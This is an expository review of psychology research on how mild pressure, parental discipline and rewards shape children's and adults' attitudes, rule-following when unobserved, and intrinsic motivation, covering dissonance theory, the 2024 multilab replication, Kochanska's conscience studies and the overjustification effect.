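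*Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, applies this to the forbidden toy. Suppose a child isn't sure how much he likes the toy. If he would have gotten into serious trouble for playing with it, he learns nothing about that from having left it alone. If the adult would only have been annoyed, the child may conclude that he didn't want it much. He could also conclude that he is the sort of boy who does as he is asked, which would give him some reason not to cheat at a game three weeks later.

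Festinger and Bem disagreed about whether people must feel uncomfortable for their attitudes to change. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a placebo pill and then had them write essays against their own views. Students who believed the pill would make them tense changed their opinions less, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This result favors Festinger, because discomfort plays no part in Bem's account. But each condition had only about ten students.

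Psychologists spent much of the 1970s looking for an experiment that would decide between dissonance theory and Bem's self-perception theory, but supporters of each could usually explain the other side's results. In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper suggested that the two theories apply to different cases. People whose behavior departs only slightly from their opinions may infer their attitudes from that behavior, as Bem described, while people who act flatly against their opinions feel dissonance.

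The two theories lead to the same advice for parents and teachers, which is to use only as much pressure as it takes to get the child to comply. Lepper called this the principle of minimal sufficiency. He drew a similar lesson about rewarding children for things they already like doing, and that became a separate line of research.

The advice to use the mildest warning that works is hard to follow, because a parent can't know in advance how mild that is. If the warning is too weak, the child takes the toy, and both theories then predict a change in the wrong direction. According to Festinger's theory, the child can justify defying an adult by deciding that the toy was worth it. According to Bem's, he learns that he is someone who takes things he has been told to leave alone. The laboratory studies don't help much here, because the children they compared had all obeyed, whether the threat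 was mild or severe.

### The 2024 replication

By the late 1960s, researchers had mostly stopped varying the payment, because too many other explanations fitted the results. Buttlar and colleagues recount that researchers varied freedom of choice instead. Every participant wrote an essay against their own opinion, but the experimenter reminded some that they could refuse and told the rest to begin. Like a payment, an instruction is an outside reason for writing the essay, so those who had to write it should feel less dissonance and change their opinions less. This procedure, called induced compliance, became the standard way to test the theory.

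Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested it on a far larger scale. They based their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students, ten to a condition, wrote about banning alcohol on campus. Croyle and Cooper had found an effect of choice several times the size typical in social psychology. Vaidis and colleagues recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and kept 3,822 after removing, among others, those who had guessed the study's purpose.

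In most laboratories, students rated their agreement with a rise in tuition fees on a scale from 1 to 9, at least a week before the main session. Most were strongly against it. At the session, a computer told them that a university committee was considering a rise and wanted arguments in favor. In one group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In another, he told them to start. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for the committee to look into. Vaidis and colleagues added this essay because people ordered to write against their own opinion may still feel some dissonance.

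Students who heard the reminder felt freer to refuse, averaging 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for those who were simply told to begin. But the reminder made no difference to their opinions. Students who had chosen to argue for higher fees ended at 2.60, a change of 1.00 point from their earlier answers, and students who had no such choice ended at 2.66, a change of 0.97. The study was large enough to detect quite a small effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results did not differ reliably between laboratories.

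Writing in favor of the fees changed students' attitudes more than writing a neutral essay did, whether or not they had a choice. The students who wrote the neutral essay moved only 0.47 points, to 2.14. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said this "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory, that inconsistency changes attitudes.

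That is possible, but the students who argued for higher fees had also spent several minutes thinking of reasons for them, and the neutral group had not. They may have found some of their own arguments convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith tried to rule out this same explanation with their recordings, and the 2024 design can't exclude it.

The students' feelings don't settle the question either. Those who wrote in favor of the fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, which fits Festinger's theory better than Bem's. But if discomfort drives people to change their minds, the most uncomfortable students should have changed the most. Instead, among those who had freely argued for higher fees, the more uncomfortable students ended up supporting the increase less. Perhaps they hated the idea most and would not change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues warn against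 reading too much into this, because they did not design the study to examine the role of feelings, and researchers disagree about how discomfort and attitude change are related.

### The dispute over the result

Dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students without a choice had not felt very constrained. The students' average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If they felt moderately free, dissonance may have changed their opinions too. Pauer, Linne and Erb similarly argued that people now see consent forms and cookie banners all the time and may assume that they can refuse anything. They also reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer had changed their opinions more.

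Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They collected 61 earlier studies that reported how free participants had felt. In nine of these, the low-choice group had felt even freer than the low-choice group in the replication, yet the researchers had still taken their results to support the theory. The replication team also suggested another possible explanation for the reanalysis's result. People with very strong opinions may both feel less free when writing against them and be less likely to give them up. Freedom and change would then go together even if neither caused the other.

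The critics also suggested that the essays were too long, that the pandemic had made people tense, and that a short task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that dissonance can't matter much in daily life if a few minutes of another task can remove it, because people are almost always in the middle of something. They accept that they have shown only that the most popular demonstration of Festinger's theory is unreliable, and have not disproved the theory.

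The objection about perceived freedom seems the best of these. It works only if dissonance depends on choice in an all-or-nothing way, so that people who feel moderately free experience as much dissonance as people who feel completely free. If more freedom means more dissonance, a gap of two points on a nine-point scale should have made some difference to the students' opinions. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which account is right.

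The older evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 experiments that varied choice and used an essay. Excluding the replication, these averaged about 17 people per condition, and none had registered its analysis plan in advance. A study needs about 86 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. Many small studies can agree and still be misleading if those that found no effect were not published.

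Vaidis and colleagues' average could still hide differences between cultures. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan to reanalyze the same data across 18 countries, predicts a stronger effect where people think of themselves as independent.

The replication tests only one part of the claim about mild pressure, that people who feel free to refuse change their opinions more than people who feel obliged. The researchers did not vary payment or threaten anyone, and they measured university students' opinions about fees minutes after the essay. So the study did not test whether a mildly warned child still leaves a toy alone weeks later, or cheats less at another game. Its result makes those findings less convincing, because they rest on the same argument from insufficient justification and the early experiments with children were small too. But telling a student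 to start typing is much gentler pressure than the severe threat at the Harvard Preschool, which was that a man the children liked would take away all his toys and never come back.

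## How discipline shapes children's conduct when no one is watching, 1967 to now

The forbidden-toy experiments compared a mild threat with a severe one, but the adult did not explain in either case what was wrong with playing with the toy. Parents often do explain. A mother who finds that her son has kept another boy's toy car may tell him that the other boy is probably looking for it and is upset. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that such remarks, repeated over years, do more than threats to make children behave well when they are alone.

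### Three kinds of discipline

In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the discipline that seventh-graders received at home with several signs of conscience. In one test, the children finished a story about someone who had done wrong, and the researchers scored how guilty each child made the character feel. *The Association of Parent/Child-Rearing Practices with Children's Reports of Shame and Guilt* (Weigel, 1974) quotes Hoffman's later definitions of three kinds of discipline.

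In power assertion, the parent uses strength or control over things the child wants. Examples are smacking, taking away a toy, and threatening to do either. In love withdrawal, the parent shows anger or disapproval without force, such as by ignoring or threatening to leave the child. In induction, the parent explains how the child's act affects other people. One of Hoffman's examples is telling a child who throws snow on the neighbors' path that the neighbors will have to clear it again. He also counted some other appeals as induction, such as those to a child's pride in being grown up.

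Hoffman reviewed the evidence in 1970 and found consistently weaker signs of conscience in children whose mothers often used power assertion. Children whose mothers used induction tended to show stronger signs, though this pattern was less consistent. Fathers' discipline seemed to make little difference.

Love withdrawal showed no clear pattern, which is surprising if conscience begins with the fear of losing a parent's love, as Freud thought. A possible reason comes from laboratory experiments in which children who had just spent time alone learned simple tasks faster when the reward was an adult's approval. If being ignored by a parent has the same effect, it makes children keener to please the people around them but doesn't help them behave well when they are alone.

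Later studies have not always found the link between induction and guilt. Weigel gave 107 sixth- and seventh-graders a story-completion test and asked their parents how they would respond to three kinds of misbehavior. Among the 80 middle-class children, guilt was not reliably related to either parent's use of induction. Among the lower-class boys, who numbered only 15, those whose mothers used more induction expressed more guilt. This pattern is nearly the reverse of Hoffman and Saltzstein's, who found their links mainly in middle-class families, but Weigel's groups were so small that she could have missed a modest effect.

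### How an explanation could outlast the parent

Hoffman's theory concerns what he called discipline encounters, in which a parent tries to change what a child is doing against the child's will. In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2000) reports that the preschoolers he studied gave in more than 80% of the time. Their parents needed two or three attempts on average, and 17 in one case.

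In his account, the parent first has to get the child's attention, which usually takes some pressure, such as a sharp voice or a disapproving look. A moderate amount gets the boy with the toy car to listen. With too little he carries on playing, and with too much he becomes so frightened or angry that he thinks only about himself and his mother.

The explanation then draws his attention to the boy who lost the car. Hoffman thought that even small children feel some distress at other people's distress. When a child also understands that he caused it, his sympathy becomes guilt.

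The boy then has to remember, without his mother's help, that taking people's things upsets them. Hoffman argued that people remember the meaning of what they hear longer than the occasion on which they heard it. The boy will therefore remember the lesson and feel some of the same guilt, but forget that it came from his mother, so the thought will seem to be his own.

Mowrer's boy becomes afraid of reaching for the car, while Hoffman's boy feels bad about making someone miserable. Hoffman's boy could feel the same about breaking a promise or cheating a customer, which look nothing like taking a car. He also has a reason that he can weigh against other reasons. But Hoffman's theory works best for rules that protect somebody. It less clearly explains why people wait at a red light on a computer screen, where crossing would hurt no one.

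There is some evidence that children forget who taught them something. In 1994, Marjorie Taylor and colleagues taught young children new facts and found that many four-year-olds soon said they had always known them. But children can forget who taught them a rule without coming to care about it, and the experiment didn't test whether they keep a rule better once they have forgotten its source.

Children may be receptive to rules about harm before they can follow much of an explanation. According to *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, infants obeyed at once in 59% of situations involving harm to others, compared with 42% of those involving danger to themselves and 46% of those involving only practical problems. The difference remained in situations where mothers had not physically intervened, but mothers may still have sounded more serious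 about hitting than about making a mess.

### Hearing the message and accepting it

Hoffman's theory explains internalization mainly by what the parent does. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, paid more attention to how the child interprets the discipline. They argued that to internalize a value, the child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it.

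If a father silently sends his daughter to her room for hitting her brother, she may conclude that he objects to noise, because her brother was screaming. She is more likely to understand the rule if her father states it clearly in words she knows, repeats it and applies it consistently. He also needs her attention, and she needs to see that the matter is important to him.

A child may understand her father perfectly and still reject what he says. Grusec and Goodnow thought acceptance depends on whether she considers his response fair, whether she wants to go along with him, and whether the rule feels like her own idea. A warm relationship may make her want to agree. Heavy pressure makes it harder for her to feel that she chose the rule, which is close to the argument behind the forbidden-toy experiments. But pressure can also help her understand him, because a child who has just lost her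 bicycle for a week knows that her father is serious.

The model could explain why the same discipline has different results in different families. *Parental socialization of moral behaviors in the context of poverty* summarizes Grusec and Goodnow's argument that the effect may depend on the child's age, sex, mood and temperament, the kind of misbehavior, the parent's sex and the family's social class. With so many conditions, researchers can easily explain any result afterwards. They can test the model properly only if they measure perception and acceptance separately, before they know how the child behaves.

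The recent paper *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* supports the claim about acceptance. In two studies it reports, what parents' use of force (power assertion) predicted depended on how children saw the parent. In one study, early use of force clearly predicted how well socialized children were later if the children saw that parent unfavorably. This held for both mothers and fathers.

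The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, whose own research started with children barely old enough to walk, objected in *Beyond Cognition* (1994) that Grusec and Goodnow's model suits older children and adolescents better than toddlers. She argued that toddlers react to wrongdoing emotionally before they can reason much about what a parent means. Grusec and Goodnow replied in *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future* that their model gives feeling as much weight as thought and does apply to preschoolers.

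### Willing and grudging obedience

Two toddlers can put their toys away when their mothers ask, one cheerfully and the other only while his mother stands over him. Kochanska called the first kind committed compliance and the second situational compliance. She thought only the first was an early form of internalization.

In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) observed 108 children in Iowa at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Each mother gave her child two kinds of instruction in a laboratory with a living room and a playroom. The "do" instruction was to pick up many toys after playing with them, and the "don't" instruction was to leave alone some very attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach.

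Observers then rated the children's behavior in 30-second segments. During the tidying, they recorded committed compliance if a child picked up toys eagerly, moved from one pile to the next without being told, or clapped after putting toys in the basket. They recorded situational compliance if the child worked half-heartedly or needed his mother to keep him working. For the shelf, they rated only the times when a child paid attention to the toys. Looking without trying to touch counted as committed compliance, as did turning away or saying something like "no-no toys". A child who stopped touching the toys when told, but soon hovered near the shelf again, showed situational compliance.

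| Age | "Do": committed | "Do": situational | "Don't": committed | "Don't": situational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 14% | 14% | 40% | 9% |
| 22 months | 21% | 27% | 78% | 9% |
| 33 months | 21% | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| 45 months | 29% | 32% | 85% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of the rated segments. The rest of the time, the children mostly disobeyed in one way or another.

### Alone in the room

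To find out what the children did without supervision, the researchers had each mother repeat the rule about the shelf, give her child a dull sorting task and go into the next room. After a minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys and left. The child then had six more minutes alone. At 33 and 45 months, each child also had five minutes alone to finish tidying.

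Children who had obeyed willingly with their mothers tended to do better alone, but only at the same kind of task. At 45 months, the correlation between eager tidying with the mother and eager tidying alone was 0.44, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between willingly not touching the toys on the shelf with the mother there and not touching them when alone was 0.38. But eager tidying with the mother had a correlation of only 0.04 with not touching the toys when alone, and willingly not touching the toys with the mother there had a correlation of 0.12 with tidying alone.

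Children's willing restraint at 22 months of age predicted their restraint when alone at 33 months, with a correlation of 0.36. Grudging obedience never reliably predicted better behavior when children were alone, and it sometimes predicted worse behavior.

Grudging obedience may still be useful. *From compliance to self-regulation*, which used data on 1,364 children, describes development as moving from situational to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. Children might need to go through the grudging stage, even if those still in it at a given age are behind the others.

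A correlation of 0.44 means one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The children also did nearly identical tasks with and without their mothers, and they tidied alone right after tidying together. They knew their mothers were behind a door and could come back. A child might therefore have been complying, keeping to the rule because he expected his mother to notice.

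Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe games in which a child can hardly win the attractive prizes without cheating. The experimenter leaves, and observers record how soon the child cheats and for how long. To measure guilt, the researchers hand the child an object that a familiar experimenter says she treasures, which they have rigged to fall apart in the child's hands. They watch for a minute to see whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologizes. The experimenter then fetches an undamaged copy and reassures the child.

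Several such tests support the idea of a general conscience more strongly than the comparison of tidying with the forbidden shelf does. Kochanska and Aksan found that children who kept one kind of rule when alone tended to keep others, and that children who felt guilty after breaking something also tended to behave better. But what the tests had in common accounted for less than half of the differences between children on any one test, so a child who never cheats at a game may still leave his toys all over the floor.

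### Why it is easier not to touch than to tidy

At 33 months, the children willingly left the toys alone in 90% of the segments but willingly tidied in only 21%. The scoring explains part of this gap, because a child could earn credit at the shelf just by looking at the toys, whereas tidying took work.

Another possible reason is that children have had more practice with prohibitions, which parents start enforcing before they start asking for chores. Distraction may also play a part, since getting interested in something else helps a child keep his hands off a toy but stops him from tidying.

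Fear may matter as well. Kochanska and colleagues measured it by children's reactions to strangers in odd masks and to a room full of peculiar objects. Children who were more fearful at 22 months were more willing to leave the toys alone at that age, with a correlation of 0.38, but fear was almost unrelated to how willingly they tidied up. This fits Mowrer's theory, since a child can learn through fear not to touch the toys on a shelf, but fear gives him little reason to spend ten minutes putting blocks in a basket.

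The ability to hold back an impulse, which psychologists call effortful control, showed a similar pattern. To measure it, the researchers had children whisper, draw slowly, or wait before reaching for a sweet under a cup. At 45 months, this ability correlated at 0.40 with willing restraint at the shelf and only negligibly with willing tidying. This complicates the test, because a child with good self-control may leave the toys alone whether or not he thinks he should.

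Self-control also seems to go with conduct that requires more than restraint, such as confessing and making amends. In *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013) studied 82 German children. Those who were better at stopping themselves in a laboratory task scored higher on a measure of internalized rules that included these behaviors. But the measure relied on mothers' reports of their children's conduct.

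### Fearful and fearless children

If moderate arousal helps a child take in an explanation, the right amount of pressure should depend on how easily the child becomes frightened. Kochanska tested this in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* with 103 children, first seen at two or three. Fearful children whose mothers used gentle discipline had stronger consciences at four. Gentle discipline made little difference for fearless children. For them, secure attachment to their mothers and having mothers who responded readily to them predicted stronger consciences at both four and five.

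Kochanska argues that a quiet reproach worries a fearful child just enough to make him listen, but hardly bothers a fearless one. Shouting loudly enough to worry the fearless child would probably make him angry. But if he enjoys being with his mother, he has another reason to go along with what she wants.

The evidence for this pattern was weaker at age five, and with only about a hundred children, differences between subgroups can easily arise by chance. Kochanska and Aksan report finding the same pattern at other ages and with other measures, including one that identified strongly reactive children by changes in their skin's electrical conductance. If the pattern is real, conscience does not always depend on fear, contrary to Mowrer's theory.

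Enjoyment may help other children too. Kochanska and Aksan describe mothers and children who cooperate readily and have a good time together. In their research, children from such pairs later enjoyed their mothers' company more, and children who enjoyed it more behaved better when alone at about age five. This was true even after the researchers accounted for the children's earlier behavior.

### Whether parents cause the difference

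All these studies compare families as they are. At 45 months, the children of Iowa mothers who used more force tended to be worse at leaving the toys alone, with a correlation of −0.32. The force may have made the children less willing to follow the rule, or children who kept grabbing things may have driven their mothers to use more force. The psychologist Richard Bell raised the second possibility in 1968 about this kind of evidence in general.

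A 1986 experiment shows that children's behavior affects how mothers treat them. Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney had mothers interact with their own sons and with other women's sons, some of whom had serious conduct problems. Mothers gave more commands and reacted more negatively to the boys with conduct problems, whether or not their own sons had such problems.

Hoffman replied in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975) that parents have much more power over children than children have over parents. Internalization probably grows out of how a child complies, so he thought it more likely to result from discipline than to cause it. The preschoolers who gave in more than 80% of the time are consistent with this view. But parents who usually get their way can still choose their methods to suit the child.

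Researchers can also try to account for the child's behavior. Kochanska and Aksan adjusted for how defiant children were and still found that those with more forceful mothers behaved less well when alone. This makes Bell's explanation less likely, but differences nobody measured, such as genes, could still explain the result. A quick-tempered father may hit his son and also pass on genes for a quick temper.

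Adoptive parents don't pass their genes to the children they adopt. In 1996, Xiaojia Ge and colleagues studied 45 adopted adolescents and found that those whose biological parents had a history of addiction or antisocial personality disorder were more hostile and antisocial, and tended to get harsher discipline from their adoptive parents. Most likely, some of the children had inherited a difficult temperament and their adoptive parents were reacting to it. The sample was small, but the result shows how a link between harsh discipline and bad conduct could begin with the child.

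Twin studies raise a broader doubt about how much discipline shapes conduct. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so by comparing them researchers can estimate how much of the difference between children comes from genes and how much from the shared environment, the non-genetic influences that make siblings alike. In 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin used this method on reports of kind and helpful behavior in several thousand pairs of twins. The shared environment accounted for 47% of the differences at age two but only 3% at seven, while the share due to genes rose from 32% to 61%.

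According to Grusec and Davidov's *Socializing Children*, Sandra Scarr argued in 1992 that ordinary differences in upbringing have little effect on how children turn out. Judith Rich Harris argued in 1995 that groups outside the family influence children more than parents do. Harris pointed out that immigrants' children soon speak like their friends rather than their parents. She thought children also learn how to behave from their friends, and that what they learn at home mostly applies at home.

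Her argument is a serious challenge to a theory of internalization, because following a rule only around one's parents is close to compliance. Kochanska's evidence on this point is slight. At 33 months, children who obeyed their mothers willingly were also a little more cooperative with the experimenter (a correlation of 0.23), but this doesn't show how they behaved with friends.

Knafo and Plomin's low figure for the shared home includes only influences that make siblings more alike, so it doesn't prove that parents have no effect. If a gentle mother's discipline works on her fearful son but not on her fearless daughter, a twin study would not attribute her influence to the shared home.

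Identical twins offer a better test, because differences between them can't come from their genes. Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (2004) asked mothers of 565 pairs of identical five-year-olds to talk about each twin. The twin whom a mother spoke of more negatively and with less warmth tended to behave worse. But the mother may have been reacting to the twin who already gave her more trouble.

### What happens when parents change

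The most direct test of whether discipline shapes children's conduct is to change how randomly chosen parents behave. In the Oregon Divorce Study, Marion Forgatch, Gerald Patterson and colleagues randomly offered some of 238 recently separated mothers a course in managing their young sons with encouragement, supervision and mild penalties. Over the next nine years, the sons of mothers offered the course had fewer arrests than the other boys and, according to their teachers, broke fewer rules. Since these reports came from police and teachers, the change must have reached beyond the home.

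The sons also spent less time with badly behaved friends, which seemed to account for part of the effect. So Harris may be right that friends matter a great deal, but parents also affect which friends a boy has.

The Oregon result isn't unusual. Alex Piquero and colleagues (2016) combined 78 evaluations of parent training for families with young children and found that it reduced antisocial behavior by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Many of the evaluations relied on parents' own reports, and parents who have put ten evenings into a course may be inclined to see an improvement.

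These trials show that parents can affect their children's conduct, but not that induction is what works. Such courses usually teach parents to praise good behavior, give clear instructions and use short penalties, and a child could respond to all of these by complying. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis, notes that it can be hard to tell why a child has obeyed.

Physical punishment has been linked to more immediate obedience but less moral internalization. In 2002, Elizabeth Gershoff combined studies of physical punishment. In the five that measured immediate obedience, punished children obeyed more, by an average of 1.13 standard deviations, although results varied widely. In the 15 that measured moral internalization, children whose parents hit them more scored 0.33 standard deviations lower. The second figure comes mostly from comparisons of families, so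 Bell's objection applies to it.

Studies that follow families over time can partly show whether harsh discipline leads to children's misbehavior or results from it. Martin Pinquart's 2017 meta-analysis of 1,435 studies found that harsh control predicted later increases in aggression and rule-breaking, and that these behaviors predicted later increases in harsh control. The associations were small in both directions, but they suggest that harsh parenting and misbehavior can reinforce each other.

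Grusec and Goodnow's model also predicts that discipline does less damage where children consider it normal and therefore fair. Jennifer Lansford and colleagues (2005) tested this with 336 mothers and their children in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Where families saw physical punishment as more normal, its link with children's aggression and anxiety was weaker but still present.

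*Understanding the Relationship between Parental Psychological Control and Prosocial Behavior in Children* cites a growing number of studies that link love withdrawal, shaming and pressing guilt on a child to emotional and social problems in East Asia too, although some psychologists have suggested that these practices mean something different to families there. The guilt in Hoffman's theory comes from noticing that someone else is hurt, whereas a parent who says "after all I've done for you" directs the child's attention to the parent.

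## Whether rewards reduce interest in what is rewarded, 1971 to now

In the early 1970s, experiments by two American teams suggested that a reward can reduce people's interest in something they already like. After the reward had come and gone, people did less of the activity than they had before anyone rewarded them. Psychologists call this fall in interest the overjustification effect, or the undermining effect. Extinction alone would not explain it. If a father pays his daughter to read, she reads more, and if he stops paying, extinction should only bring her back to about where she started.

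The idea that rewards reduce interest is the reverse of Festinger's. A boy who obeys a mild threat has too little outside reason for obeying, and may supply one of his own. A girl who is paid to read a book she likes already has her own reason to read it, so the payment adds one she doesn't need. If the payment can displace her own reason, then paying a child for being honest may make the child less honest than before.

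### Paying students to solve puzzles

In the 1960s, most psychologists explained behavior by its external consequences, which did not account well for play and curiosity. Animals explore and handle objects without any reward, and in 1950 Harry Harlow observed that introducing rewards could disrupt this activity in monkeys. In 1968, Richard de Charms suggested that the same might happen to people because they like to feel that they are the origin of what they do, and a reward can make them feel like a pawn of whoever offers it.

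Edward Deci tested whether rewards reduce interest in an activity in experiments that grew out of his doctoral dissertation, published as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 students came to three sessions on different days and fitted three-dimensional blocks together to match drawings. Partway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The student could carry on with the puzzles, read a magazine or do anything else, while an observer secretly recorded how many seconds he spent on the puzzles. Researchers call this the free-choice measure, the time a person spends on an activity when no reward is offered and other activities are available.

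In the second session, Deci paid half the students a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them there was no money left to pay them. The paid students spent much less time on the puzzles in the last break than in the first, and the unpaid students showed no comparable drop. Ordinary extinction would only have returned the paid students to their starting point.

Another 24 students went through the same sessions with praise in place of money. When one of them solved a puzzle, the experimenter told him he had done very well and that many people never finished it. The praised students stayed interested, while interest declined among those who heard no praise.

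Deci also ran an experiment at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. Afterwards the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. It is hard to learn much from this, because a disagreement within a team of four could have slowed it down. Speed is also a doubtful measure of interest, since a student who enjoys writing headlines may linger over them.

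The puzzle experiments were weak too. Each group had 12 students, and the effect of money fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. In *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, Calder (1975) raised several objections to Deci's methods. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, who work within the theory that Deci went on to develop, acknowledge in *Beyond Reinforcement* that the groups differed in interest before anyone was rewarded, and that arts students and technical students seemed to react differently.

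When other researchers later repeated Deci's experiment with money, again with 24 undergraduates, both groups spent less time on the puzzles as the study went on. Students varied greatly, and the money made no clear difference. But an experiment this small would usually miss an effect of the average size found in later studies, so this result is weak evidence, about as weak as Deci's.

### The Good Player award

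Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a better experiment in 1973. They put felt-tip pens and paper in the classrooms of a nursery school at Stanford University and watched through a one-way mirror to see who chose to draw. They picked 51 children, aged three to five, who had shown interest in the pens.

An adult then took each child to another room to draw for six minutes. He showed some children a "Good Player" award, a card with a gold star and a ribbon, and asked whether they would like to draw to win one. Other children heard nothing about an award but received the same card when they finished. A third group neither expected nor received an award.

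One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again, and observers recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing. Children who had drawn for the award spent 8.6% of that time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those who had received the award as a surprise and 16.7% for those who had received nothing. Judges who did not know which group each child was in also rated the drawings made for the award lower in quality.

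The surprise award separates the effect of receiving a reward from the effect of acting in order to get one. Both rewarded groups received the same card, so any pride in owning it, or disappointment that a second card never came, should have affected them about equally. Only the first group, which had drawn in order to get the card, lost interest.

This is also a better test than Deci's of whether a change lasts, because the children drew in their own classroom more than a week later, with nobody offering awards. But an award can surprise children only once or twice. If a teacher hands out a card after every drawing, the class will soon expect one.

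Other researchers have found similar effects of expected rewards in preschool and elementary school children, using different activities and prizes. Results for surprise rewards have been less consistent. *The overjustification effect* (1995), a meta-analysis of 50 experiments, supported the theory where it predicts a loss of interest. The results were less favorable where the theory predicts no difference between rewarded and unrewarded people, as with surprise rewards.

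### Why a reward might lower interest

Lepper and his colleagues explained their result with Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes from what they do. A child who draws without being asked can conclude that she likes drawing. If she draws to win a card, she can explain her drawing by the card, and she may conclude that she doesn't care much for drawing itself. She can't reach this conclusion if she learns of the card only after she has drawn.

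This account is difficult to accept because it requires rather subtle reasoning from four-year-olds. In 1976, Rachel Karniol and Michael Ross told kindergartners about two children who had played with a toy, one of them for a reward, and asked which child had really wanted to play with it. Many chose the rewarded child. A child who reasons this way about other people should leave Lepper's experiment thinking she likes drawing more.

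Deci's explanation, which follows de Charms, is that people need to feel that their actions are their own, and someone who works for a payment feels controlled by the payment. On this view, other kinds of pressure should also reduce interest, even without a reward, and some experiments have found that they do. In 1975, Lepper and Greene told some preschoolers that a television camera would be watching them while they did puzzles, and these children later showed less interest in the puzzles. In 1976, Teresa Amabile, William DeJong and Lepper found that a deadline similarly reduced students' interest in word games.

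Deci's account also explains why praise is different. People can learn from praise that they are good at something without feeling pressured, though this depends on the wording. In 1982, Richard Ryan found that students who were told they had done well, "as you should", later spent less time on the task than students who were told only how well they had done.

These results fit both Deci's explanation and Lepper's. A child who knows she is on camera may feel pressured, and she may also infer that she did the puzzles because someone was watching.

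Other psychologists think the effect has little to do with autonomy or self-knowledge. One possible explanation is contrast. A task that used to pay a dollar seems less attractive when it pays nothing, much as a salary cut hurts even if the lower salary once seemed generous. Another is satiation. People who are paid usually do more of the task, so they may be tired of it when the payment stops.

Satiation is a poor explanation for the nursery school result, because every child drew for six minutes and then had a week or more to recover. Contrast explains it better, since only the children who had been offered a reward for drawing could notice that the offer had ended. If either explanation is right, however, the loss of interest should soon pass. In experiments that Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky published in 2017, people chose repeatedly between a task and a distraction, and were paid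 for the task for part of the time. They chose the task less often right after the payment stopped, but soon returned to their earlier level. The reward substantially increased the total amount they did when the paid period was included. Experiments with a single free-choice break, like Deci's, can't detect such a recovery.

The theories also disagree about what people lose. If Lepper is right, people who have been paid for an activity should come to believe that they don't like it much. Ayabe, in *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, separated liking an activity from wanting to do it again. Fifty-four adults in a brain scanner played a game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. One group got money for succeeding, another got praise, and a third got nothing. All three then played again without rewards. After each round, they had free time, and Ayabe counted how often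 they chose to play.

When the reward stopped, people in the money group chose the game less often, while those in the praise group kept choosing it. The brain's reward areas responded to the game as strongly as before in both groups, and responded less only in people who had never been rewarded. People who had been paid seemed to enjoy the game as much as before but no longer seek it out. This fits Deci's explanation, or the contrast explanation, better than Lepper's.

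The evidence is weak because each group had only 18 people and activity in a brain region is an indirect sign of pleasure. Results from earlier brain-scan studies also conflict. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues reported that the brain's response to the same game dropped after payment ended, but a later team led by Albrecht could not replicate this.

### Why the averages disagreed

By the 1990s there were about a hundred experiments, with results in both directions. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 of them in a meta-analysis. They concluded that rewards in general did not reduce intrinsic motivation and that praise increased it. They found harm only when people were promised a tangible reward just for doing a task, and they considered that harm minimal. They thought teachers had little reason to worry about using rewards.

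In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. The reduction appeared whether people had been rewarded for taking part, finishing or doing well. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect.

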